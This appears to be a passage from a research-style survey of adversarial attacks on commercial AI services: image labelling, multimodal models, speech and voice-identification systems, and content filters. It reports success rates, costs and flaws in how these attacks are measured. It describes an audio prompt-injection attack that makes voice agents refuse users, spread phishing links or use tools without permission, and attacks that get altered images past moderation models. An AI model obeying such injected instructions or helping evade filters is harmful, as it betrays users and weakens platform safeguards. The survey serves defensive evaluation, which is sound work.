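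Some services also lack Facebook's outer layers. Apruzzese and colleagues mention Google Translate, which anyone can use freely, and describe an attack that made it translate wrongly by changing particular characters. Because Google Translate shows its output at once, an attacker gets the direct feedback that Facebook withholds. The case for treating the threat as a low priority is therefore much stronger for a social network fighting spam than for a service that sells immediate answers to anyone with an account.

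### What evidence would change the argument

The best test of the argument for a low ranking would be to attack complete products with every layer switched on, counting the attacker's working hours as well as the queries. If moderately skilled people regularly got through in little time and with few queries, the argument would lose its main support. It would also be weaker if criminals started paying for tools that calculate adversarial examples while simpler tricks still worked, because that would mean the simpler tricks were no longer cheaper.

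The opposing view would be hard to defend if skilled attackers kept failing against complete products, or if criminals ignored free and reliable attack tools even after companies had blocked easier attacks. A lack of reported attacks is much weaker evidence against it, especially because Apruzzese and colleagues found it extremely difficult to tell whether someone had calculated an alteration or guessed it.

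Outsiders can run some of these tests on services that return an answer directly. They mostly depend on the operator for tests of systems like Facebook's, and none of the 88 papers tested such a system.

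## Do the attacks work on commercial image recognition?

The attacks work on both commercial image-labelling services and multimodal models, which can describe a picture in sentences. Outsiders can test labelling services more easily than most commercial AI products, because anyone with an account can send a picture and read the labels that come back. The early demonstrations on Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision covered few pictures and few methods, but researchers have since run much larger tests and moved on to multimodal models. The measured success rate depends on what researchers count as a success. In one 2026 test, the same attack on the same model succeeded 92.5% of the time by the usual standard and 20.6% by the strictest one.

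### A large test on four platforms

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (Mao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) was the first large, systematic test of transfer attacks on vendors' own image services. The researchers attacked Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition and two Chinese platforms, Baidu Cloud and Alibaba's Aliyun, with no knowledge of how the vendors had built or trained their models. They tested two tasks, naming the object in a photograph and telling whether a face belonged to a man or a woman. Google did not offer the second. For each task, they altered 200 photographs in 180 ways each, using different combinations of substitute model, training data and attack method, which produced 36,000 altered pictures.

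On average, the attacks did poorly. These are the results for objects, averaged over most of the 180 combinations:

| Platform | Correct label missing | Substitute model's wrong label present |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| AWS Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Aliyun | 6.4% | 9.7% |

On faces, the error rates ran from 2.8% to 11.7%, depending on the platform and the sex of the person.

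Mao and colleagues liken the average over every combination, which includes many bad ones, to the result an inexperienced attacker would get by choosing at random. They also estimated how much each choice added to the success rate. For one family of substitute models, the best choices add up to about 45% on Google, 42% on Baidu, 30% on Aliyun and 29% on AWS. An attacker who knew which choices worked could therefore expect to succeed fairly steadily, though less than half the time.

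The same experiment tested six conclusions from laboratory research. Only one held in full, that simple attack methods transfer better than elaborate ones. Three failed, because simpler substitute models were not reliably better, no single substitute design was best for attacking commercial services, and fooling the substitute by a wide margin (on one standard measure) often did not help. Laboratory researchers had also concluded that targeted attacks almost never transfer. On the real platforms, a small but clearly nonzero share of them did.

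An operator therefore can't work out its exposure from tests on public models or from its service's ordinary accuracy. The four platforms were about equally accurate on unaltered pictures, yet the attacks removed the correct label more than three times as often on Google as on Aliyun. Mao and colleagues discourage readers from ranking the vendors by these figures, because their study used only ten categories of object and they had to decide by hand which labels counted as correct.

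### What counts as a wrong label

The success of an attack is harder to judge on a commercial service than on a laboratory classifier, which usually gives one answer from a fixed list. A commercial service returns several labels, each with its own score. When Mao and colleagues sent AWS an unaltered photograph of a baseball, it returned "sports" at 91.7%, "sphere" at 86.7% and "baseball" at 78.9%. All three are right, but checking only the top label for "baseball" would count this result as an error. The researchers therefore set a minimum score for each platform and counted a result as correct if the right label scored above it. The minimum was 50% for Google and AWS and 10% for Baidu and Aliyun, which give low scores to many of their labels.

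The vendors' labels also differ from the researchers' labels. A picture in the laboratory category "weapon" may come back as "gun" or "knife", and a baseball may come back as "sport". Mao and colleagues read each platform's responses to the unaltered pictures and listed the labels they would accept for each category. An attack succeeded only if no acceptable label remained above the minimum score, so an accurate label that first appeared on an altered picture would count as an error, which may have raised the rates a little. In the table, the substitute's wrong label appeared on Aliyun more often than the correct label disappeared, which is possible because one response can contain both.

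Services also mislabel unaltered pictures. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) reports tests on the labelling services of Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei, which gave the correct label for an average of 60.3% of unaltered pictures. Five older transfer attacks lowered that to between 22.9% and 35.7%. Counting every wrong label as a success would give the strongest of the five a 77% success rate, even though the services mislabelled about 40% of the pictures without any attack. The fall from 60.3% to 22.9% is a fairer measure and is still large.

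### Mistakes that inflate attack results

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) point out in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks* that most researchers test query-based attacks on a model running on their own computer rather than on a commercial service, which is faster and cheaper. Attacking 1,000 pictures with 1,000 queries each would cost about $1,000 on a typical commercial service. Sending the queries one at a time would take between 6 and 23 days, at half a second to two seconds per answer.

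Researchers working on their own computers can feed altered pixel values straight into the model. A customer of a live service has to send an image file, so the attack has to survive compression and resizing. The file is usually larger than the picture the model receives, which leaves the attacker many more pixels to search. A file can't contain brightness values below 0 or above 255, but tests of at least one well-known attack used such values. Wu and colleagues found mistakes of this kind in several widely used attacks.

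To measure the effect of encoding and resizing, Wu and colleagues ran three attacks on 1,000 pictures, first directly against a model and then through a cloud service. Two of the attacks succeeded much less often through the service, and the third succeeded only about 5% of the time in either case. The service appears to have been DeepAPI, which Wu and colleagues built from public models, so the comparison is good evidence about encoding and resizing but does not measure any vendor's product. The attacks also did not account for these steps, and Sitawarin and colleagues had already found that an attacker who does can recover the lost strength.

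Research on face recognition has the same weakness. Some people alter their own photographs so that recognition systems cannot match them, and papers on methods for doing this report success rates above 90%. A deployed system finds the face, straightens it and crops the picture before trying to match it. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) read the code or papers for thirteen such methods. For methods published after 2021, none of the evaluations they could read included the straightening step. When they put the same altered photographs through all the steps, the success rate of a standard transfer attack fell from 54.8% to 24.3%, while that of another attack fell only from 92.9% to 86.0%.

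The scoring was also too lenient. Ten of the thirteen methods used the same four thresholds, from 2021, to decide whether two faces match. These thresholds should accept about 1% of false matches, but on whole photographs they accept between 2.3% and 5.4%.

Parlayıcı and colleagues undid most of the loss by designing the alterations to account for the missing steps. This raised the success rate by 24 to 58 percentage points on a commercial system and on three recognition models that had not been used to prepare the attacks. Laboratory figures are therefore probably too high for attackers who ignore these steps, though they may be about right for those who account for them.

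### The 91% result on Google Cloud Vision

Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) tested an attack on Google Cloud Vision in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search*. They prepared alterations on 20 public models at once and used the service's answers to adjust them. The attack changed the top label on 91% of 100 pictures that the service had originally labelled correctly, with an average of 2.9 queries per picture. At the price of about $1 per thousand queries that Wu and colleagues give, the queries cost roughly a third of a cent per picture, not counting the attacker's own computing.

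Differences between the two tests may explain why this result is so far from the 23.2% that Mao and colleagues measured on the same service. Cai and colleagues combined many models and learned from the service's answers, while Mao and colleagues did neither and averaged their results over good and bad choices. They also defined success differently. Suppose Google labels a photograph of a beagle "dog" at 95% and "mammal" at 94%, and an alteration swaps the two scores. Cai and colleagues would count this as a success because the top label changed, but Mao and colleagues would count it as a failure because "dog" still has a high score.

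The small sample is a reason for caution, though not the main one. With 91 successes out of 100, the true rate for similar pictures probably lies between about 84% and 95%. Other tests on commercial services are even smaller. *DP-TRAE* (2025) reports 92% success on Baidu with only 50 pictures, which gives a range of about 81% to 97%. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) describes a Baidu test on 60 pictures that used two definitions of success: a wrong top label, and the stricter condition that the correct label is missing from the top five. More researchers should report both, because readers can then see whether the correct label dropped out of the top five or only lost first place.

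The 91% is probably a better guide than the 23% to the chances of someone determined to get one particular picture mislabelled, because they would choose a strong method and try more than once. Mislabelling matters less to a product that uses the whole list of labels. A photo search, for example, would still find the beagle under "dog". There is no sign that labelling services have fixed this weakness since. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested their label-only method on Imagga, Google Cloud Vision, Tencent and Baidu, and it outperformed the strongest earlier method on all four.

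### Multimodal models in 2026

Attacks on multimodal models are usually more ambitious. The attacker picks a source picture and an unrelated target picture, then alters the source so that a model describes it as if it were the target. If the source shows a dog and the target a street market, the attack succeeds when the model describes a market. The studies below all used transfer attacks.

The average success rate of 66.7% in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, an October 2026 study, comes from tests in August on five commercial models. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of pictures and asked each model for a description of at most 25 words. They had already run the same pairs on older models from the same vendors, so it is possible to compare generations:

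| Vendor | Older model | Success rate | Newer model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 69.6% | GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.7% |
| | | | GPT-5.6 Terra | 59.6% |
| | | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.2% | Claude Opus 5 | 75.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.6% | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 81.2% |

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models were somewhat harder to fool, and the newer Google model was slightly easier. But in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, May 2026), a newer Anthropic model was easier to fool. The paper's attack succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. With 1,000 pairs, that difference is too large to be chance, and every attack in the comparison that worked more than 1% of the time also did better on the newer model. In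 the same study, GPT-5.4 was much harder to fool than GPT-4o. These results don't look like a steady trend, so a customer shouldn't assume that a new version is safer.

Attacks have improved faster than the models, so a model that looks fairly resistant when it comes out can look weak a few months later, even if it hasn't changed. M-Attack, a 2025 method, succeeded against GPT-5.4 between 22% and 23% of the time in three 2026 papers. Newer methods reached 44.5% and 60.8% on the same model in May and 67.2% in October. The highest figure is 77.2%, from *One Attack to Fool Them All*, a September study that reports an average of 77.1% across ten commercial models. Its test may be slightly easier than the others, since M-Attack scores 29.1% there, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

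Letting a model reason for longer before it answers doesn't seem to protect it from these attacks. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, compared ordinary and reasoning versions of three models. With reasoning, the attack's success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers suggest that the alteration corrupts the model's perception of the image before any reasoning starts, so the reasoning builds on that error. *One Attack to Fool Them All* likewise found that more reasoning effort gave no reliable protection and sometimes made the attack more effective.

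Comparisons between papers still need care. An attack called AdvDiffVLM succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 1% of the time in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, but 27.7% of the time in the October study, probably because Yuan and colleagues held every attack to the same size of alteration, while the October researchers exempted this one. Results also varied with sample size. On six older commercial models, the October attack averaged 85.5% with 100 pairs of pictures and 75.0% with 1,000. The researchers had used tests on 100 pairs to choose the attack's settings, which may have inflated the result of the smaller test.

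### How researchers score a description

Two descriptions of the same scene seldom use the same words, so researchers usually ask another language model to compare them. The model under attack describes the altered picture and, separately, the target picture. The second model, often GPT-4o, then rates how similar the two descriptions are from 0 to 1. The usual threshold for a successful attack is 0.5. Some researchers count a score of exactly 0.5 as a success and others don't, which could affect the reported success rate if the second model tends to give round scores.

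A pass at 0.5 is fairly generous. Wang and colleagues told their judge to give 0.5 to 0.7 to descriptions with the same subject "but different perspectives or missing details", and 0.8 to 0.9 to highly related descriptions of the same subject. They also reported how often their attack succeeded at higher pass marks:

| Pass mark | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 | Claude 4.6 | Claude 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
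| 0.5 | 92.5% | 60.8% | 70.2% | 69.2% | 76.5% |
| 0.6 | 81.4% | 40.8% | 50.5% | 51.4% | 60.0% |
| 0.7 | 73.7% | 31.8% | 41.3% | 41.9% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 54.3% | 17.7% | 25.5% | 25.0% | 30.7% |
| 0.9 | 20.6% | 3.0% | 7.9% | 9.0% | 9.5% |

Only the standard changes between rows; the attack and the models' answers stay the same. Even the gap between Claude versions depends on the standard, shrinking from 7.3 percentage points at 0.5 to half a point at 0.9.

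A pass mark of 0.9 is probably too strict, because an attacker rarely needs nearly identical meaning. A mark of 0.8 seems a reasonable test of whether the model saw what the attacker intended, and at that mark the attack worked on about 18% to 31% of pairs for the four newer models in the table. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on four other models, where the best attack averaged 19% at 0.8 and two older attacks averaged 11%.

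The judge can also be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that mistakes by language-model judges inflated the reported success of several attacks, and that some apparent progress may come from exploiting the judge. Those judges were deciding whether a text was harmful, which is harder than deciding whether two captions describe the same thing, so the errors here may be smaller. If the model describes the unaltered target badly, the judge compares the attack with a bad reference description. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) recommends using known correct descriptions where they exist.

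The scoring makes attacks look weaker than they are because it counts a wrong description as a failure unless it matches the attacker's target. For example, an attempt fails if the attacker wanted the model to describe an altered picture of a dog as a market and the model describes a bicycle instead. The share of altered pictures that models misdescribe in some way may therefore be higher than any figure in these tables.

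### What a wrong description means for a product

These results show that someone without access to a commercial model's parameters can often control the general subject of its description. The failure can occur across vendors and questions. In an example from *One Attack to Fool Them All*, a single altered picture led six commercial models to describe a market scene, both when researchers asked for a description and when they asked questions about the picture.

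People may be able to see the alterations, despite claims that they can't. Wang and colleagues compared their altered pictures with the originals using a standard measure of visual similarity, and the average score was about 0.73, where 1 means identical. A person would still recognise the original subject, but someone looking closely might well notice the tampering.

When a model describes an image wrongly, the model has failed, but whether the whole system fails depends on how the product uses the description. For an app that describes online photographs to blind users, the description is the whole product, so a wrong one fails the user, who may have no way to check it. An insurer that uses a model to sort photographs of damaged cars is at less risk, because it also has the claim form, the repair bill and perhaps an adjuster who looks at the picture.

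In the insurer's case, a fraudster would want the model to see a dent that isn't there in a car that otherwise looks the same. The judges in these tests deliberately ignore small differences, so the 67% success rate for changing what the model sees as the subject is not an estimate of how often someone could change one chosen detail. The rate doesn't carry over to documents either. Wang and colleagues say their attack struggles when the target is full of dense text and the source has strong, contrasting patterns, so it may be harder to pass off an ordinary picture as a particular invoice or identity card.

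Most of these researchers also sent small pictures through a programming interface with a single fixed instruction. A finished product adds its own instructions, may resize the picture differently and often gives the model other information about the case. *One Attack to Fool Them All* goes further by testing content moderation, where the model's answer determines whether a picture is allowed.

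## Speech recognition and voice identification

Most of the image attacks above were sent to the model as files. An attacker can also send a file to a speech service, but a voice assistant takes its input from a microphone, so an attack on it has to work after being played through a loudspeaker and across a room, despite any background noise. Attackers can cause three kinds of harm, each requiring a different attack. A smart speaker might carry out a command that its owner did not notice. A transcription service might write down words that nobody said. A bank's phone line might accept a stranger as a known customer.

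### How speech differs from images

Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), survey attacks on speech systems and describe how these systems usually work. Software picks out the parts of a recording that contain speech and removes the high frequencies. It then cuts the sound into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and reduces each frame to the features that matter most to the human ear, using formulas hand-written by experts. The model estimates how likely each character is in each frame. For the word "lock", it may produce "llo-ockk", which a decoding step turns into a word. Voice identification shares the early steps but ends with a score for each known speaker.

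An attacker who wants the output "open the door" has to control a whole sentence. One second of speech fills at least 50 frames, and the system uses earlier frames to interpret later ones. In another survey, *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) add that audio is larger, with 8,000 or 16,000 values per second against 784 in a small picture of a digit. That comparison can understate how large images are. The colour picture in the worked example above has 150,528 values, about as many as nine seconds of audio at the higher rate, so time and decoding are probably greater obstacles than input size.

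Echoes, background noise and cheap loudspeakers can destroy a perturbation before it reaches the system, as can compression and lost data on a phone line. Abdullah and colleagues point out that the same distortion hardly affects how well a system recognizes ordinary speech.

### The 2021 tests on commercial platforms

The broadest test of commercial speech products comes from Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information*. They used one attack on cloud services and another on voice assistants:

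| | Cloud services | Voice assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, Tencent, iFlytek, Jingdong | Siri, Cortana, Google Assistant, Amazon Echo, iFlytek |
| How the audio arrived | As a file | From a loudspeaker about 15 cm away, in a quiet laboratory |
| Queries while preparing the attack | 10,000 to 30,000 | None |
| Average success rate | 100% | 52% |

Five of the six companies supplied transcription services, and the researchers' attack succeeded against each of them with all ten everyday commands, such as "open the door". The researchers also got Microsoft's and Jingdong's speaker-recognition services to accept audio as a chosen person's voice every time. The attack used only each service's final decision, which was either the transcript or the speaker's identity. Google and Microsoft also returned confidence information, but the attack did not use it, so hiding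 the scores would not have stopped the attack.

Five older methods that used only the final decision also scored 100% on the same services, so the 100% is less impressive than it looks. *ALIF* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) explains that an attack of this kind usually starts with a recording of the command, which the service already recognises, and gradually disguises it. The attacker almost always ends up with a working attack, so the quality of the disguise matters more. In Zheng and colleagues' transcription tests, the original sound had on average about 27 times the power of the added noise, compared with about 7 times for the best of the five older methods.

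The voice assistants recognised 26 of 50 clips, with up to three plays allowed per clip. Siri, Cortana and iFlytek's assistant recognised six of ten each, while Google Assistant and the Echo recognised four each. With so few clips, the true success rate for similar audio could be between about 39% and 65%.

The fall from 100% to 52% can't be attributed to the room alone, because the attacker also had less information. The attack could correct itself thousands of times on the cloud services but got no feedback on the assistants. A second test is a better guide to the effect of the physical setting. When the researchers played the clips from 50 cm away in a noisy café, the success rate fell from 60% to 20% on Siri and from 40% to 20% on the Echo. The distance and the noise changed together, so this test can't separate their effects.

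Zheng and colleagues also asked 37 volunteers to listen to the clips that had worked. After one hearing, they could make out most of the command only about 6% of the time, but they thought the clip sounded normal only about 11% of the time. An owner in the room would probably notice an odd noise without realising it was a command.

Attacks have become much cheaper since then. Cheng and colleagues needed 35 queries on average for audio submitted directly, and succeeded at least 95.8% of the time across four commercial transcription services. When they played audio through the air to the same services, they succeeded 81.3% of the time. At their estimate of about $1,200 for 300,000 queries to Google's service, 35 queries would cost about 14 cents, compared with about $40 for the 10,000 that Zheng and colleagues used on Google. Cheng and colleagues also found that older attack audio often stops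 working when the vendor updates its model, so the attacker has to start again. They designed their audio to survive updates.

Cheng and colleagues also describe how an attacker could cause harm with a false transcript. The attacker uploads a video with altered sound, which viewers hear as stuttering and blame on a bad connection, while the automatic subtitles show offensive text that the attacker chose. The sound doesn't have to travel through a room, and the attacker can check the subtitles before publishing the video.

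### Whether attacks transfer between speech systems

The two surveys disagree about whether attacks transfer between systems. Abdullah and colleagues found that gradient-based attacks "almost universally fail to transfer", even between two copies of a system with the same design, training data and random starting point. They attribute this to small random differences in how graphics chips carry out the training. The exception they make is for attacks on the hand-written sound-processing steps, which many systems share.

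Chen and colleagues used a similar gradient method but made the audio more robust to noise. Five of their ten commands transferred from an open model to other systems, including Microsoft's commercial service. Results varied widely by command, with Microsoft's service recognising "turn off the light" in 87 of 92 clips but "open the front door" in only 13 of 59. These figures overstate how often the attack would work on a device, because the researchers counted a success if the command appeared anywhere in the service's top five transcriptions, while a device would normally act on the first.

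Both surveys can be right. A typical clip made for one speech system probably fails on another, but an attacker can make it more likely to work by making it sound more like the real command. Zheng and colleagues did this in their attack on voice assistants, and those clips had louder noise than the ones they sent to cloud services. Audio attacks that transfer between systems therefore seem easier for listeners to notice.

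*Who is Real Bob?* (2019) reports that attacks on voice identification transferred between most pairs of test systems 34% to 68% of the time, and less often when the systems differed more. Zheng and colleagues later tried the method on two Microsoft services, and all 200 attempts on each failed. They suspected that Microsoft had upgraded its systems.

### General models that take sound

Newer assistants often feed sound directly into a language model without transcribing it first, and the model may also be able to search the web or send email. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a user gives such a model a recording that someone else has altered. The alteration is an adversarial example that acts as a prompt injection, and it sounds like a slight echo. Without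 knowing what the user will ask, the attacker can make the model begin its answer with instructions of the attacker's choice, which the model then follows.

With full access to 13 models, the attack succeeded 79% to 96% of the time on average, depending on the misbehaviour. The researchers then sent altered audio to three commercial voice agents:

| Misbehaviour | Microsoft Phi-4 Multimodal | Mistral Voxtral Mini | Mistral Voxtral Small |
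|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the audio | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refusing the user's request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| Giving false information | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Giving a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Taking on a chosen persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Using tools without permission | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The researchers had a large advantage because they could prepare their audio on open versions of the first two models, and the third shares its audio component with the second. They also sent only clips that had already worked on their own computers. They say that transfer between model families remains weak, and they tested no phones or smart speakers. Their results are a serious warning to companies that sell services built on models they also publish, but only weak evidence that closed assistants are vulnerable.

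Changing a synthetic voice's phrasing and delivery may be a better jailbreak method than altering the sound directly. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) found that it worked better on GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both older closed models.

### Voice identification and cloned voices

A voice-identification system scores how closely a caller's voice matches a stored voice and accepts the caller if the score is high enough. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sold such a system to call centres. Customers could set the acceptance threshold from 0 to 100, according to the AWS technical documentation page *AuthenticationConfiguration*. The system gave a separate score, from 0 to 100, for how likely the voice was to be fake.

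AWS's decision to end support for this product on 20 May 2026 isn't good evidence that fake voices had defeated it. Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* reports that Amazon referred customers to another voice-identification company, and quotes a consultant, Simon Marchand, who blamed Amazon's handling of the product.

Voice cloning, in which software imitates a person from recordings, is probably now an easier way to get past a voice check than an adversarial example. Published data on how often clones pass a bank's check is hard to find, so this comparison is based mostly on what each attack requires. Zheng and colleagues queried the speaker-recognition services 10,000 times for each person they impersonated. On a bank's phone line, that could mean thousands of failed calls. An attacker using a clone needs recordings of the customer but can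 prepare everything before the first call. A clone is also closer to ordinary speech, so a phone line should distort it less than it would an adversarial perturbation. The clone may also fool a human employee.

In Il Sole 24 Ore's *Voice cloning e banche* (2026), banks describe their countermeasures against cloned voices. *Deepfakes, social engineering push identity checks into live conversations* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the vendors Netarx, Onecom and Pindrop have added checks that continue throughout a call. Fraudsters stole €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram using AI impersonation, but *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* (McConvey, 2026) describes the theft as messaging fraud, which suggests that they deceived people and not a voice-identification system.

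Voice cloning is a weaker substitute for adversarial audio in the other two cases. Anyone in the room can easily understand a cloned voice saying "unlock the front door", and a clear voice in a video doesn't produce subtitles that contradict the sound.

### What product safeguards prevent

A device can ask for confirmation before it does anything risky. If a hidden command tells a smart speaker to unlock a door, the question "Unlock the front door?" alerts anyone nearby. This doesn't help much if the house is empty and a recording can answer "yes", so it is safer to ask on the owner's phone. There is little evidence on how well confirmation works. In the 2026 tests on open models, Chen and colleagues tried to make three models read a user's calendar and then email its contents to the attacker. The attack worked 95% and 83% of the time on two models but only 59% of the time on Voxtral Mini,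 which often requested the user's confirmation before sending the email. Voxtral Mini did this without being required to, and a product that always required confirmation would probably do better.

Speaker checks, which make a device respond only to its owner's voice, should stop many commands hidden in music or video. In 2021 Zheng and colleagues still listed making a single recording that could fool both speech recognition and speaker recognition as a problem for future research. But a good voice clone may defeat the check. The check also does not help when the owner asks an assistant to summarise an altered recording, because the request is in the owner's real voice.

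Some products could also check whether a sound comes from a person or a loudspeaker, which is called liveness detection. This could catch both cloned voices and adversarial examples played in a room. Abdullah and colleagues were cautious about it in 2020, because several methods relied on models that an attacker could also fool, and one worked only within 6 cm. Another worked at 5 metres and withstood adaptive attacks. They knew of no defence against attacks over the phone, where banks would need one most.

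A second factor, such as a code or an approval in the bank's app, is the strongest of these protections against a stranger on the phone, because the bank can still refuse the transfer if the voice check wrongly accepts the caller. The second factor fails if the fraudster persuades the customer to read out the code or approve the payment, so the app should show the amount and the recipient.

None of these measures protects a transcript. One check designed for speech transcribes part of a recording separately and compares the result with the same part of the full transcript, because cutting an adversarial example often stops it from working. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, this perfectly separated the clips they had made for cloud services from ordinary commands. It scored only 68% on the clips for voice assistants, where guessing would score 50%. Training the model on attacks also helped,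 but it raised the share of words that an open speech system got wrong from about 11% to 20%. A transcription company would be unlikely to accept that, so for a court record or a medical note it is safer to keep the original audio and have a person check the important passages.

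## Content filters and image matching

Anyone who wants to post forbidden material has to get it past a content filter, so people have more reason to fool filters than most other commercial AI systems. Platforms generally combine three methods. A classifier estimates how likely a new picture or comment is to break a rule. Perceptual hashing computes a short code from each image, and because similar-looking images get similar codes, the platform can recognise known forbidden pictures. Human moderators review doubtful cases.

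A new photograph of a beating isn't in any database, so only a classifier or a person can catch it. A known abuse image has already been judged, so the platform only has to recognise it, even if someone has cropped or compressed it.

Classifiers make many mistakes even when nobody attacks them. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested five widely used image classifiers and three built on multimodal models on about 10,000 real and AI-generated pictures. It scored each classifier by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier catches most unsafe pictures and seldom flags safe ones. The average F1 was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking pictures but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. The best performer, OpenAI's older GPT-4V, still missed some neo-Nazi symbols in tattoos. The multimodal models were harder to fool with altered pictures than the conventional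 classifiers, but attackers with full access to a model could still fool them.

### Five cloud platforms in 2019

Many websites rent a filter from a cloud company. In *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) attacked the filters of AWS, Microsoft Azure, Google, Baidu and Alibaba with only black-box access. They collected 100 pictures each of pornography, violence and politicians, and kept the ones that a platform clearly flagged. They altered these pictures and counted an attack as successful if the platform's verdict changed completely.

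Li and colleagues summarised the results as evasion of about 100% with simple changes and over 90% with finer ones. The first figure holds for all eleven detectors, but the results for finer changes are much more mixed:

| Platform | Kind of picture | Clearly flagged before alteration | Highest evasion rate with finer changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Pornography | 95 of 100 | 46% |
| Baidu | Violence | 32 of 100 | 100% |
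| Baidu | Politicians | 45 of 100 | 96% |
| Google | Pornography | 90 of 100 | 78% |
| Google | Violence | 30 of 100 | 75% |
| Alibaba | Pornography | 67 of 100 | 36% |
| Alibaba | Violence | 67 of 100 | 72% |
| Alibaba | Politicians | 49 of 100 | 86% |
| AWS | Pornography | 84 of 100 | 50% |
| AWS | Politicians | 57 of 100 | 84% |
| Azure | Pornography | 54 of 100 | 91% |

Finer changes got past only three of the eleven detectors more than 90% of the time, even with the most effective method for each. Li and colleagues tested only one of their three finer methods on AWS because its free query allowance didn't cover the others, so AWS might have done worse if they had tried all three.

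The simple changes were often plainly visible, and some badly damaged the picture. That probably matters to someone distributing pornography, whose audience wants to see it clearly. It matters less for a politician's face, which people can recognise even in a very poor picture. Li and colleagues point out that someone could add an insulting slogan to such a picture and the filter might not block it.

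Altering a picture also helped less when the filter was weak to begin with. In 2019, Google did not clearly flag 70 of the 100 violent pictures even when they were unaltered, so someone posting such pictures usually didn't need an attack. Finer changes would have raised that number to about 93. Baidu failed to flag only 5 of the 100 unaltered pornographic pictures, and the same kind of attack would have raised that to about 49.

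The attacks cost little. For the methods that relied on repeated queries, the median number of queries per successful picture ranged from 50 to 1,710, depending on the platform and the kind of picture. At the prices Li and colleagues list, that comes to about a dollar at most, and they stayed within the free allowances. They reported the weaknesses to the companies, which have had years to change their filters since, so these rates describe the filters only as they were when tested. The study also provides little evidence about human review, because the researchers left out the pictures that Alibaba would have referred to a person.

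### General models as moderators

A platform can now ask a multimodal model whether a picture breaks its rules. In September 2026, *One Attack to Fool Them All* reported a test of this on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, using pictures from Qu and colleagues' collection. The researchers asked each model whether a picture contained a particular kind of unsafe content, and covered four kinds: illegal activity, violence, sexual content and shocking content. These are the average detection rates:

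| Model | Unaltered pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.3% | 9.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.7% | 1.0% |

The models often justified their wrong verdicts by describing harmless scenes. They described some violent pictures as people walking near a wall or as a decorated kitchen. A moderator who read only the model's explanation would have no reason to look further.

These results are worse for the defender than most of the 2019 results. Li and colleagues counted only pictures that the filter had originally caught. By that measure, the 2026 attack evaded GPT-5.5 at least 88% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 at least 98% of the time. It was also a transfer attack, so an operator watching for suspicious runs of queries would have seen none. The comparison with 2019 is rough because the pictures and the size of the alterations differed.

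More reasoning probably wouldn't protect an AI moderator from the attack. The researchers didn't test this on moderation decisions, but more reasoning gave no reliable protection when models described pictures. In that test, the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% at high effort.

The researchers asked two general models to judge images and did not test a platform's full moderation system. A platform can add hash matching, user reports, human review and account checks, like Facebook's outer layers. It can also tell the model to flag anything doubtful, which should catch more unsafe pictures but would also flag more safe ones. The test therefore shows that a general model is a poor choice as the only filter, but it doesn't measure how many altered pictures would stay up on a real platform.

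### How many more pictures get through

The effect on a platform's users depends on how many uploaders alter their pictures. Suppose people upload 5,000 unsafe pictures in a day and the platform filters them with a model that performs like GPT-5.5. If nobody alters anything, the filter misses

5,000 × (1 − 0.763) = 1,185

If uploaders alter 100 of the 5,000 pictures, it misses

4,900 × 0.237 + 100 × 0.909 ≈ 1,252

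That is about 67 more. If they alter all 5,000, it misses

5,000 × 0.909 = 4,545

Each altered picture adds about 0.67 to the expected number of misses, so uploaders would have to alter roughly 1,760 of the 5,000 pictures, or 35%, to double the number that get through. As long as few uploaders do this, the platform would reduce harm more by improving its filter's ordinary accuracy than by making it robust to altered pictures.

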